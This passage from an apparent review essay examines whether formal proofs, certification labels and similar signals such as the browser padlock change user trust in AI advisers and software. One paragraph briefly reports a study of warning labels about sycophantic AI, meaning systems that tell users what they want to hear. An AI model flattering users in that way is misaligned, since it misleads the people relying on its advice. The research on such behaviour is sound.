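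In the last part of the survey, Carreira and colleagues asked participants whether each of several failures that formal verification could help prevent would make them stop using a password manager. Ninety-six per cent said they would stop if their vault were exposed, and 92.5 per cent if the password generator produced predictable passwords. The lowest figure, 54.5 per cent, was for a generator that ignored the user's instructions, for example by leaving out requested numbers.

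Almost all users want their passwords kept safe, but they would presumably be just as happy if careful testing achieved this. Their answers are therefore weak evidence for Carreira and colleagues' inference that users value the guarantees formal verification provides. The answers are more useful as a guide to which properties are worth proving. The figures suggest that a company that can afford to verify only one thing should start with the vault. The paper's discussion mistakenly calls the unpredictability of generated passwords the least important feature, although it ranks second in the paper's own figures.

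### Whether people know what will influence them

Participants who say a proof would make them more willing to use a product are predicting their own behaviour, which people do not always do well. People can even be wrong about what they already do. Of the 200 people in the password survey, 52 per cent said they did not use a password manager, but two-thirds of these were using one without realising it, because they saved passwords in their browser when it offered.

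Asking people which adviser they prefer can also give the wrong idea of whose advice they will follow. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with real financial incentives and 1,176 participants, who received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed the AI's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but when free to choose an adviser, most chose the human.

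Even a real change in opinion may have little effect on behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels disclosing that an AI system was sycophantic, or tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The labels made people trust the system slightly less and rate it as slightly less objective. Trust in the system's performance fell by 0.11 standard deviations, below the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The labels had limited effect on how much the system's advice swayed people.

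These results make it risky to infer from the password survey that people would install a verified product, or to infer from people's wish for verified AI that a verification seal would bring in more money. The comparison is imperfect, because a warning differs from a proof and advice about a personal matter differs from an investment.

### Whether the findings conflict

Most people say they want a proof, but the FinBot experiment found no sign that a proof increases trust. Both can be true, because a survey like the one on password managers counts how many people a proof would influence at all, while an experiment measures its average effect. Suppose a proof would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale for 86.5 per cent of people and do nothing for the rest. Those people could truthfully say that a proof makes a difference to them, but average trust would rise by only 0.04 points,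 which is too little for the FinBot experiment to have detected.

A weak preference could still matter in a market. If two banks offered advisers with the same fees and record, and only one adviser had a proof, even a slight preference would decide the choice. If each customer saw only one adviser, as FinBot's customers did, the two might still get almost identical ratings. The password survey is consistent with this possibility but does not test it, because participants rated factors and did not choose between products.

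People may also expect a bank to have checked its software thoroughly, and so assume nothing is wrong when it doesn't mention any checks. The FinBot group without assurance read nothing about quality checks, but they weren't told that the adviser was unverified. If people treat verification as a minimum standard, a proof would add little to their trust, but learning that the adviser had failed verification might reduce it sharply. An experiment could test this by adding a group that is told the adviser failed.

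Carreira and colleagues' suggestion that formal verification increased some users' trust is the only claim that conflicts with the FinBot results. It rests mainly on the interviews and self-reports, so the FinBot experiment is much better evidence about average trust. The suggestion could still be right about some users. Researchers could test this by asking people how much they value proofs, waiting a week or two, and then showing a claim of proof to a random half of them. If the claim had more effect on people who had said they valued proofs, surveys would at least help to identify the customers for whom a proof is worth advertising.

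## Proofs compared with certification labels

Long before companies could advertise a proof, they could reassure customers by paying an outside body to certify a product and printing its mark on the packaging. Researchers have tested such labels on AI systems far more often than they have tested claims of proof. The label experiments are therefore a useful guide to how people might respond to a proof, though how useful depends on how similar the two cues are.

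### Who vouches, and for what

A certificate is a statement by an outside body that a system or its maker meets a set of criteria. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. A company asks for an audit, and outside auditors check its product against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A separate committee then reviews their report, and the company has to fix any faults before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

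A proof is a kind of evidence, and a company can produce one without involving anybody else.

| | Certificate | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for it | An outside body | Whoever reports the proof, often the provider |
| What it covers | A set of criteria for the product, the maker or the way the maker works | One stated property, for every input in a range |
| How the claim could be false | The auditors missed something, or the company copied the mark | Nobody finished the proof, its assumptions fail, or the company runs a different system |
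| Who can check it | People with access to the company's records and staff | Anyone with the files, a proof checker and some training |
| When it lapses | On a set date | When the system or its surroundings change |

Tausch and colleagues distinguished certificates from proofs differently in the FinBot experiment. Their certificate covered standards and processes, and their proof covered correct functioning. Many real certificates are about processes, but some are about what a product does. An inspection body could certify, without a formal proof, that a program found 95 per cent of skin cancers in a test. Most patients would find that certificate more useful than a proof that small changes to a photograph never alter the program's answer. Engineers could also prove something about a process, for instance that the bank's software never installs a new version of the adviser until two people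 have approved it.

A certificate stating that someone has checked a proof is a harder case. Suppose TÜV runs a proof checker on the bank's files and certifies that the checker accepted the proof. The customer is relying on TÜV's word, as she would with any other certificate. But TÜV needs less judgement than usual because it doesn't have to decide whether the adviser is "fair", which two honest auditors might disagree about. A rival bank that doubts the certificate could rerun the checker if it had the files, but it would need access to the first bank itself to repeat an ordinary audit.

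If the bank announces a proof that no outsider has examined, the announcement is, for the customer, in practice what certification researchers call a self-declaration, a company's statement that its own product meets a standard.

A product can be both "certified", which describes who stands behind a claim, and "proved", which describes the evidence for it. The label experiments mostly tested the effect of an outside body's approval, which a claim of proof alone lacks.

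### Asking the same people twice

Scharowski and colleagues showed the Swiss label to 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population in age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing illness, approving a loan or screening job applicants). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each case and how willing they would be to use it. Then they read about the label and rated the same two systems again, supposing that both had earned it.

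| | Before | With the label | Share of the gap to 100 that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 18% |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 18% |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 20% |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 16% |

All four increases were statistically significant. They were larger at high stakes, and Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have more effect there. But the high-stakes ratings started lower, so they had more room to rise. In every case, the increase was a little under a fifth of the room available (last column), so the stakes themselves may have made no difference.

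The hiring system is an exception. Willingness to use it rose from 36 to 64, closing over two-fifths of the gap to 100, while willingness for the price comparison rose only from 75 to 80. But only about a fifth of participants chose the hiring scenario, and they may have differed from the rest.

The before-and-after design probably exaggerates the label's effect. No group rated the systems twice without hearing about a label, so nobody knows how much ratings would have changed anyway. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71 per cent said yes. Those participants may then have felt obliged to give higher ratings to match that answer. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although the researchers say they worked independently.

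The same team interviewed 12 other people about the label. They liked it mainly because it addressed their worries about personal data. But they missed a measure of how well the AI performed, and some feared that a label without one could encourage "blind trust". Eleven implied that the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two thought the same of "fair user interaction". In the survey, 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

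Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label with three levels. A hundred German speakers rated 16 imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, most of which carried a red, yellow or green light for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust, intention to use the product and the amount people said they would pay all rose from red to green. Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. Advertising slogans made no difference.

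Pfeuffer's experiment shows that people understood the colours on the labels and took them seriously. Pfeuffer concludes that labels of this kind can help people calibrate their trust, but the experiment could not test this. It paired colours at random with products that did not exist, and no thresholds separated the levels, so there was no actual trustworthiness for people's trust to match. Participants would have responded just as readily to a green light that a manufacturer had awarded itself, as long as they believed it was genuine.

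### Comparing separate groups

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which labels raised trust considerably, even though the use of separate groups made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers were varying. Participants imagined applying for a job with a company that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation, and others saw no label. The second experiment added a group that saw a longer label, which also listed seven European principles for trustworthy AI. The third used the longer label and added other AI systems.

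The questionnaires measured cognitive trust, which is about competence, separately from affective trust, which is about good intentions and integrity. All answers were on seven-point scales. The table gives the increase over the group without a label.

| | First experiment, short label | Second, short label | Second, longer label | Third, longer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the experiment | 128 | 232 | 232 | 846 |
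| Cognitive trust | 0.95 | 2.06 | 2.63 | 0.79 |
| Affective trust | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.97 | 0.94 |
| Intention to use | 1.10 | 2.21 | 2.46 | 0.64 |

The effect on cognitive trust more than doubled from the first experiment to the second, although both used the same scenario, the same short label and similar groups of mostly young people living in Germany. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that. The increase of 2.06 points is also about two standard deviations, whereas learning whether FinBot had made or lost money shifted trust by 1.25. It seems implausible that a logo and a short explanation would affect trust more than five years of returns.

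The third experiment is a better guide because it was much larger and its participants resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. In that experiment, the longer label raised cognitive trust by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is still substantial. FinBot's certificate and proof produced no comparable increase.

In the third experiment, half the participants considered high-stakes systems, which assessed job and university applications, and half considered systems that recommended music or television series. The label raised trust by about the same amount in both groups. Trust in the unlabelled systems was also fairly similar across the groups, which fits the idea that the label's effect depends more on how much room trust has to rise than on the stakes.

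Part of the difference in this experiment may come from suspicion of the unlabelled system. All participants read that some AI systems had earned a certification label, and those who saw an unlabelled system read that it had not received one, which some may have taken as a bad sign. Suspicion can't explain the whole difference, because in the first experiment the group without a label read no such statement, and the label still made a difference of nearly a point.

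Each person in the third experiment also rated a second system, which never had a label. People who had seen a label on the first system gave the second one 3.92 for cognitive trust, against 4.21 from people who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was lower by a similar amount, but their affective trust was not significantly lower. The first system screened job applicants and the second screened students, so people weren't choosing between them, but seeing a label on the first still slightly lowered their opinion of the second.

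The results for affective trust, which was measured with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being," are a reason for caution. The researchers expected the label mainly to affect judgements of competence, but in two of the three experiments it raised affective trust about as much. Participants seem to have treated the label as a general recommendation and extended it to qualities that an audit could not find in software.

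### When a certified system makes mistakes

People in these experiments never used the systems they judged, but the 644 people in the later experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues did. They initially preferred a certified system, but after using their system, they judged it by how reliable it was. According to OwnYourAI, the certificate also made people slightly less vigilant at first (3.67 against 3.87 without it), and that difference disappeared with use.

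The certificate's one effect was that people were more disappointed by an unreliable system if it was certified. Psychologists call such a mismatch between expectation and outcome an expectation violation. Greater disappointment went with lower trust, so a company that certifies a poor product may gain a little trust at first and lose it soon afterwards.

OwnYourAI also reports a benefit among people with an unreliable system, who followed its correct advice more often if they had seen a certificate. The certificate may have stopped them from dismissing all of the system's advice, some of which was right. Whether they made better decisions overall depends on how often they also followed its wrong advice.

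A claim of proof could disappoint users more sharply, since "mathematically verified" sounds like a promise that nothing will go wrong. The FinBot experiment did not support this, as trust in the verified adviser did not clearly fall more after a loss than trust in the others. But the proof had not raised trust in the first place, so people had no extra confidence to lose.

Mistakes also affect the two kinds of claim differently. A certified diagnostic program can miss some infections without making its certificate false, because the criteria allow for errors. But a single portfolio over the 45 per cent limit refutes the bank's claim of proof.

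### Whose approval people want

A certificate depends on the body that issues it, so several researchers have asked people who that should be. In the Swiss survey, 49 per cent of answers named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and 5 per cent a company. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch surveyed 404 people in the UK. Each person rated, from 1 to 7, how far they would approve of one type of certifier for eight uses of AI.

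| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial outside company | 4.19 |
| The provider itself, by self-declaration | 4.17 |

The government scored significantly higher than commercial certifiers and self-declarations, and no other difference was significant. The differences were larger in an earlier pilot study, in which each person rated every type of certifier. People may exaggerate their preferences when the options appear side by side, which could explain the contrast, but Blösser and Weihrauch also changed other things between the two studies.

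The bottom two rows matter most for the bank. People approved of a company that vouched for itself almost exactly as much as they approved of an outside company that checked it. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference. For decisions about mortgages and insurance, approval did not differ clearly between any of the certifiers. If people treat claims of proof the same way, many would not object that the bank had nobody to confirm its claim, although they should. However, participants were asked whether they approved of an arrangement, which is a weaker test than asking whether they would believe its verdict.

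Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about certification. According to OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, the lay users viewed certification more favourably and treated a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system. The experts' trust depended on how rigorous the certification process was. Both groups wanted an independent certifier. Thirty interviews are too few to establish how common these views are. The experts' attitude resembles that of Keles, the verification specialist who gains little confidence from the words "formally verified" alone.

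The two groups also disagreed about checks after certification, with laypeople preferring one every year and experts preferring one after each update. The experts' schedule suits proofs better, since a proof no longer applies once the bank retrains its adviser.

To prevent fraud, the experts favoured technical safeguards such as cryptographic labels, while the laypeople wanted strict laws and penalties. A verified adviser needs both, because cryptography won't stop a bank from advertising a proof it does not have. Similarly, Scharowski and colleagues note that the CE mark appears on some products that do not meet European quality standards.

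### Why FinBot's certificate did not raise trust

A label raised trust in MyJob by most of a point, yet oddly, TÜV's approval had no effect on trust in FinBot. The 2024 seal study found no general effect either. Some experiments tested the same people repeatedly and others compared separate groups, which explains some of the disagreement between them. It doesn't explain the difference between the MyJob and FinBot results, because de Almeida and colleagues and the FinBot researchers both compared separate groups.

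The issuer's familiarity doesn't explain it, since TÜV is well known in Germany and the foundation behind MyJob's label was unnamed. The stakes don't explain it either, since investing €100,000 is a serious decision and labels worked at least as well for serious decisions as for trivial ones.

The "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing, does not explain it either, because people did not initially trust FinBot much more than the other systems. Without any assurance, FinBot scored 3.16 for trust and the system for spotting infections scored 3.19, apparently on the same five-point scale. Unlabelled systems in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues scored 4.27 out of 7 for cognitive trust. All of these scores are slightly above the middle of the scale. In the Swiss survey, ratings still rose from around 70 out of 100.

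The wording is a more convincing explanation. In the third experiment on labels, participants read that a label means a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy" and then answered questions about whether they trusted the system, so the description practically gave them the answer. FinBot's certificate, by contrast, came with a warning that TÜV's tests did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly.

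Timing probably contributed too. MyJob's applicants knew almost nothing about the system apart from its purpose and label, while FinBot's customers could also judge it by the interview and the portfolio. The infection experiment also suggests that timing matters, because the certificate affected trust only until people had seen the system at work. Researchers could test both explanations by showing FinBot's certificate with and without the warning, and asking about trust either immediately or after the portfolio.

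### What carries over to proofs

If a proof influences customers' trust at all, that influence will probably fade as they gain experience with the system, as a certificate's does. The fading doesn't depend on the kind of evidence behind the label, because people learn from a system's results, which they can see far more easily than they can judge an audit or a proof.

The preference for independent certifiers should also carry over to proofs, where there is more reason for it. A layperson can use news reports or her own dealings with a company to form some opinion about whether it protects her data. She can't judge this way whether a proof exists, so she depends more on whoever confirms it.

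Proofs, like labels, could make people lose trust in systems that lack them, provided that people notice the proofs. This would be reasonable if most good advisers could easily get a proof. But a bank may lack one because its adviser failed verification, because the bank never tried, or because the adviser is built on a language model too large for existing tools. Customers cannot tell which, so they might lose trust in some sound advisers only because engineers cannot yet verify them.

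The benefit of a more detailed label is much less certain to carry over to proofs. In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, a list of seven principles raised cognitive trust by about half a point more than the short label did. Each principle gave people another reason to trust the system, whereas detail about a proof tends to narrow the claim. "Mathematically verified" becomes "never puts more than 45 per cent of a risk-averse customer's money into stocks", and a customer who had imagined something grander may trust the adviser less after reading it. Her trust would then be better calibrated, but the label would look like a failure in a survey of average trust.

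The size of the label effects is the finding least likely to apply to proofs. MyJob's label amounted to a statement that the whole system was trustworthy, and people responded to it as one. An honest summary of a proof could not claim that much. The Swiss interviewees valued their label mainly for its assurances about personal data, which a proof about portfolios does not address, and the proof would also lack the accuracy figures they wanted. A proof does have an advantage over some of the label's vaguer criteria, because it gives a definite result once someone has chosen the definition. One interviewee, a retired teacher, complained that words like "fair" are subjective, unlike the natural sciences, "where you calculate and then there's a result".

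The FinBot experiment varied the issuer and the evidence together, so it cannot show how the two cues compare. A fairer comparison would need four groups, one for each combination of issuer (the bank or TÜV) and evidence (a process audit or a proof). About 780 people in total would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two issuers, or between the two kinds of evidence, because each comparison would use everyone's answers. Testing whether TÜV's name helps a proof more than it helps an audit would require about four times as many people to detect an advantage of that size.

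## Understanding what has been proved

Suppose customers trust the adviser more after reading the bank's claim of proof. Some may now be confident that it will keep their stock holdings below 45 per cent, and others that it will make them rich. Both groups might give the same answers to a questionnaire about trust, but only the first has understood what was proved.

A claim that engineers have proved a property of an AI system succeeds as a trust signal only if people then rely on the system more for that property and no more than before for anything else.

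### Four possible reactions

The table shows how a customer might react to a proof that the adviser respects her risk limit. The proof does not establish that the adviser earns good returns.

| | She relies on the adviser more | She relies on it no more than before |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting her risk limit (proved) | Justified: she stops checking every month whether it has bought too many stocks | A missed benefit: she leaves her money in a savings account for fear of a portfolio that the adviser would never recommend |
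| Earning good returns (not proved) | A mistake: she invests the deposit for a house because she expects a quick profit | Justified: she goes on judging its likely returns by its fees, its record and the state of the market |

Each customer has a reaction in both rows, and an overall trust score combines the two. Suppose a customer starts out 70 per cent sure that the adviser will respect her limit and 60 per cent sure that it will make a profit over five years. If the claim raises the first figure to 95 and leaves the second at 60, she has understood it well. If it raises them to 80 and 70, half of the increase is unjustified, namely the 10 points about profit. The average of her two answers rises from 65 to 77.5 in the first case and to 75 in the second, a difference that few experiments could detect.

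We can't tell from the amount a customer invests whether she understood what was proved, because a customer who feared only a reckless portfolio can reasonably invest more after reading about the proof.

A proved property can also affect what a customer should expect in other respects. The limit on stocks caps what she can lose on them in a crash, so she can be less afraid of one. It also reduces what she gains in a boom, so if she thought it through, she might expect slightly lower returns than before.

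### How people stretch an assurance

In the late 1990s, American and Canadian accountants offered online shops a seal called WebTrust. It covered a shop's business and security practices, but not the quality of its goods. Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust SM Assurances*, gave 106 accounting students a case about a company that sold online. The seal did not make the students more confident about the company's practices, but it did make them think better of its products.

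The mistake also mattered for sales, because product quality was the most important influence on whether students would buy from a site with the seal. The students were training for the profession that issued the seal, so ordinary shoppers may well have understood it no better. The Journal of Accountancy warned its readers that shoppers might assume the accountant behind the seal guaranteed the goods.

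Another experiment, *To Trust Or Not To Trust*, found that the WebTrust seal made a website seem more trustworthy. This may not be a success for the seal, because a rise in overall trustworthiness could come from either row.

People also read too much into the official approval of medicines. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* reports what American patients think it means when the Food and Drug Administration approves a cancer drug. Many said that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which is roughly right, but others assumed that it "helps most people" or is better than the standard treatment. *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports a national survey in which pharmacists understood the approval standards fairly well, but their answers suggested that they too might overestimate the proven benefits of drugs with the agency's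 "breakthrough" designation.

### The browser padlock

The best-studied case is the padlock that web browsers long displayed beside a site's address. It meant that the browser had connected through HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts traffic so that nobody in between can read or alter it. HTTPS does not protect users from the site's owner, who may be a thief. Like a claim of proof, the padlock stood for a real mathematical safeguard that covered one property and that few users could check.

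In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) showed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. At the end of the survey, everyone saw the padlock and ticked the meanings they thought it had.

| Meaning | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| The website is secure | 74% |
| The connection to the website is secure | 70% |
| It is safe to enter data on this website | 51% |

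Only 11 per cent expected a secure connection and nothing else, while 59 per cent expected a secure connection along with other protections and 30 per cent expected only other protections. The researchers, who worked for Google, conclude that 89 per cent had misconceptions. That is probably too harsh, because someone who ticks "the website is secure" may simply mean the connection. The 51 per cent who thought it safe to enter data were more clearly mistaken, since a thief's website can have a padlock too. On this more cautious reading, about half of the participants overestimated what the padlock guarantees.

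Of the participants who saw the padlock, 74 per cent had earlier said they would probably go ahead with an order from the shop, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw no icon. Much of this difference could reflect sensible caution, because a missing padlock used to mean that the connection was unencrypted and so unsafe for card details.

Misunderstanding the padlock seems to have led some participants to trust the shop without good reason. Among participants who mentioned the padlock when they assessed the shop, 88 per cent of those who misread it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of those who understood it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues report this difference as significant. But if only about one in nine of these participants understood the icon, as in the whole sample, the 75 per cent figure comes from about 30 people and could easily be off by ten points or more.

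The researchers then showed everyone the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, which explains that the connection is secure. Among those who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share who would continue with their order rose from 17 to 78 per cent. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues see this as a reason to steer users towards fuller information. The panel answered the worry about encryption, but it gave no evidence that the shop was honest. The researchers did not test whether it would reassure people just as much about a fraudulent shop.

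Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar in 2023. It had redesigned the icon in 2016 because users misunderstood it, but the redesign did little to help. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains that HTTPS had become normal, with over 95 per cent of pages in Chrome on Windows loading through it. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords and card numbers, used it too. The FBI and other organisations warned people that the padlock did not mean a site was safe.

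By then, on a rough calculation, the padlock was only weak evidence that a site was honest. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite in their slides a security company's estimate that 82.7 per cent of phishing attacks in early 2021 used the certificates that HTTPS requires. If 95 per cent of honest sites and 82.7 per cent of phishing sites have a padlock, a user who is 90 per cent sure that a site is honest should be about 91 per cent sure after seeing the padlock.

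Chrome replaced the padlock with a "tune" icon, a symbol commonly used for settings. According to the Chromium Blog, the new icon does not imply "trustworthy". Chrome still warns users when a connection is not secure. If proofs became routine, banks and regulators could similarly flag advisers that lack one. Customers would still need to know which property an unverified adviser might violate.

### Checking that the words match

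Shoppers could not see how the padlock's meaning differed from what they thought it meant, but students who used *LeanSide* could make that comparison for every step of a proof. The system translates what a student writes into Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker, and tries to prove each step. It then translates the formal version back into ordinary mathematical language and displays it beside the student's words. The component that translates back does not receive the student's text, so it can't hide a mistranslation by copying the original.

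The word "verified" convinced students only once they knew what the system had verified. One student had rated their confidence in a proof at 2 out of 5 and was surprised to see the whole proof marked as verified. They became more confident only after comparing each step with the intended meaning and reading a note that filled in a suspected gap.

Students were good at this comparison. According to *LeanSide*, they agreed with experts on 87 per cent of the accurate translations and 83 per cent of the inaccurate ones. But they concentrated on steps with error messages and sometimes skipped those marked green for verified.

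This was risky because the system occasionally changed a step's meaning, most often when the step was wrong. Experts judged it had mistranslated 22 of the 117 incorrect steps. In a dozen cases, it had silently corrected a small slip because Lean would otherwise have rejected the statement. The green mark then applied to something the student hadn't written. The designers made students click "this is what I meant" for every step before handing in their work, but most left this until the end.

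Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know that formal code was behind the feedback, even though reading the code gave them no further information they needed. One said, "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind". Like the bank's customer, this student drew confidence from something unreadable, but could also check the translation.

The study had no comparison group that saw only the word "verified", so other features of the system may have contributed to the students' confidence. Most of the students were studying computer science, and all knew enough mathematics to judge a step.

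A bank customer could not do that, but she could check the specification. The bank might show her what its proof means for a few imaginary people, including one whose risk score is just too high for the limit to apply. It could ask whether these outcomes match what she means by "averse to risk". If she says no, she has found a gap between the specification and her wishes before investing any money. The *LeanSide* results make this approach promising, but nobody seems to have tried it with customers.

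### Telling people about limits

It would be simpler to tell users what a system cannot do. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and an AI system that estimates whether a photographed skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Participants read one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the system was confident
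- two in which it was unconfident
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction

Each person then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The tenth of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with several measures of the system's performance. They conclude that only the demonstration of limits reliably affected calibration, and only in ratings of individual predictions. It had no clear effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system after they adjusted for differences between participants, such as how readily people trust AI.

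People who had seen the demonstration of limits rated their trust in the predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who had seen no examples. Being open about weaknesses therefore need not frighten users off, and may even make a provider seem more credible. But only the first group had seen examples, so some or all of the increase may have come from having more information of any kind. Trust did not differ significantly between people who saw the demonstration and people who saw the same mix of examples without it.

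It is also unclear how much better calibrated the higher trust was, because the group that saw the limits differed significantly from the group with no examples on only three of the six performance measures.

Ventura and colleagues argue that the predictions people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Participants received one of five sets of predictions, and the set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their trust matched the system's performance, while the introduction added about 3. Part of that gap may come from how the match was measured, because the distance between rating and performance would have varied from set to set even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained about 6 per cent of the variation and the introduction added about 5.

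Participants' calibration did not noticeably improve over the 15 predictions. But only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants had little chance to learn from the system's mistakes. A bank customer has an advantage because she can see on her statement how much of her money is in stocks.

The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. If people barely distinguish "I trust this prediction" from "this prediction is accurate", abstract questions about trust probably won't show whether they have understood a proof. Better questions would be how likely the adviser is to exceed the limit and how likely it is to lose money.

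### Explanations for real investors

Better explanations may also have little effect on what people do. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real customers of a French robo-adviser. The service asks customers about their finances and recommends a risk level from 2 to 10. About half the customers also saw a chart showing the factors behind the recommendation, such as investment horizon and attitude to risk, and how a typical person at that level scores on each.

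Customers who saw a chart explaining an AI recommendation were not detectably more likely to follow it, although much of the literature on AI explanations expects such an effect. Across 4,645 contracts signed over 105 days, customers accepted the recommended level in 55.3 per cent of cases with the chart and 54.6 per cent without it (p = .666). The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to +3.5 percentage points, so a large increase is very unlikely.

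One strength of the trial is that people were investing their own money. Its main weakness for this question is that the chart explained why the adviser made a recommendation, while a proof claim is about what the adviser will never recommend. The analysis also included only customers who signed a contract, so the acceptance rates would not show whether the chart persuaded more people to sign up.

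Acceptance is also a poor measure of understanding. A good explanation should make some customers more willing to follow the advice and help others see that it does not suit them, so the two effects could cancel out. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues found no sign of this in how far customers departed from the recommendation, and suggest that many had already decided what they wanted.

Customers chose a different risk level from the one recommended in 2,093 cases, or 45 per cent, and in nearly four-fifths of these they chose a higher one. Most of those who rejected a recommendation of level 8, which puts 70 per cent into stocks, chose level 10, which is all stocks. If the bank in the running example lets customers change their portfolios in this way, a proof about its recommendations does not guarantee that anyone ends up with less than 45 per cent in stocks, and an honest claim would have to include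 this limit.

### Three ways to word the claim

Research on differential privacy, another mathematical guarantee, shows that wording affects what people expect. Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise to them. *I need a better description* (2021) describes a study in which people were told, in one of six ways, that this technique would protect their information, and were then asked which kinds of leak they still expected. The descriptions raised people's expectations of privacy, but the kinds of leak they expected to be protected from depended on which description they read.

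*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review of the field, calls the resulting expectations "haphazard and incorrect". *I need a better description* recommends either training users to understand the descriptions or stating directly which information flows differential privacy protects, perhaps in something like a nutrition label.

The bank could word its claim in at least three ways. No experiment has compared them, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the evidence above.

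| | Bare label | Property in plain words | Property and its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Our adviser is mathematically verified." | "If you are averse to risk, our adviser will never recommend putting more than 45 per cent of your money into stocks. We have proved this mathematically." | The same, plus: "The proof does not cover profits, fees or your other investments. You could still lose money." |
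| Reliance on the risk limit | Little change | Rises among customers who care about it | Rises about as much |
| Reliance on returns | Rises for some customers | May still rise a little | Little change |

The prediction for the bare label is the most likely to hold. A customer who doesn't know that there is a limit can't rely on it, so any extra trust must come from her own guess about what "verified" means. Shoppers overestimated what WebTrust and the padlock guaranteed, as did the three people in ten who thought the whole password manager was verified. FinBot's claim of "correct functioning" was almost as vague as a bare label and did not raise average trust, so a bare label may mislead a minority of customers without benefiting the bank much.

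Stating the property should help because a customer can compare it with her own worries. The bank could make the claim clearer by using her answers to tell her whether she counts as averse to risk, so that she does not have to assume it. But plain wording will probably not stop people from inferring more than the claim states. Chrome's panel described the connection quite precisely, and people still became much more willing to buy from a shop they knew nothing about. Some customers may likewise reason that a bank able to prove one thing must be good at investing.

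There is less evidence about telling people the limits of a proof. The skin-cancer experiment suggests that disclosing limits need not reduce trust, but it did not test whether people stopped relying on the system for the wrong things. FinBot's warning may have cancelled out any benefit of the proof, but it was about "standards and appropriate processes", which few people could connect to their money. "You could still lose money" is easier to understand and corrects the most important mistake. It might also reduce the disappointment people feel when certified systems fail, because customers who never thought the proof meant they would profit have less reason to feel misled by a loss.

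Researchers could show each wording to a separate group, with a fourth group reading no claim. Everyone would estimate the chance that the adviser keeps to the limit and the chance that it makes a profit over five years. The best wording would raise the first estimate most without changing the second. Researchers could also ask participants whether the bank has broken its promise if the stock market halves and a cautious customer loses a fifth of her money. Anyone who says yes has misunderstood the proof, however much they trust the adviser.

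### A fixed proof and changing trust

A customer who understands the claim when she signs up will still revise her opinion of the adviser as she uses it. Salehi Fathabadi argues that formal verification, as engineers now practise it, cannot support trust that changes in this way. Trust grows when a system does well, falls when it fails and may recover later, but a proof's verdict never changes. Salehi Fathabadi calls the assumption that trust stays fixed the "static trust fallacy", and also warns of "certification theatre", in which a system meets every formal requirement without addressing what people want to understand or control.

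Salehi Fathabadi's remedy is to verify how trust changes. The paper sketches a logic for stating rules such as this one:

G(evidence → F(appropriate change in trust))

G means "at all times" and F means "at some later time". The rule therefore requires that whenever a user receives evidence about a system, her trust eventually changes appropriately. In the paper's example, self-driving vehicles adjust how much they rely on signals at a junction after those signals prove inconsistent.

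Engineers could in principle prove this about vehicles, because they write the vehicles' software, but they cannot prove it about a bank's customers. The rule sets no deadline, so a customer who took ten years to react to a failure would satisfy it. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which changes are "appropriate", which the formula leaves to criteria that someone else must supply. Salehi Fathabadi presents the example as an illustration and reports no working system or experiment.

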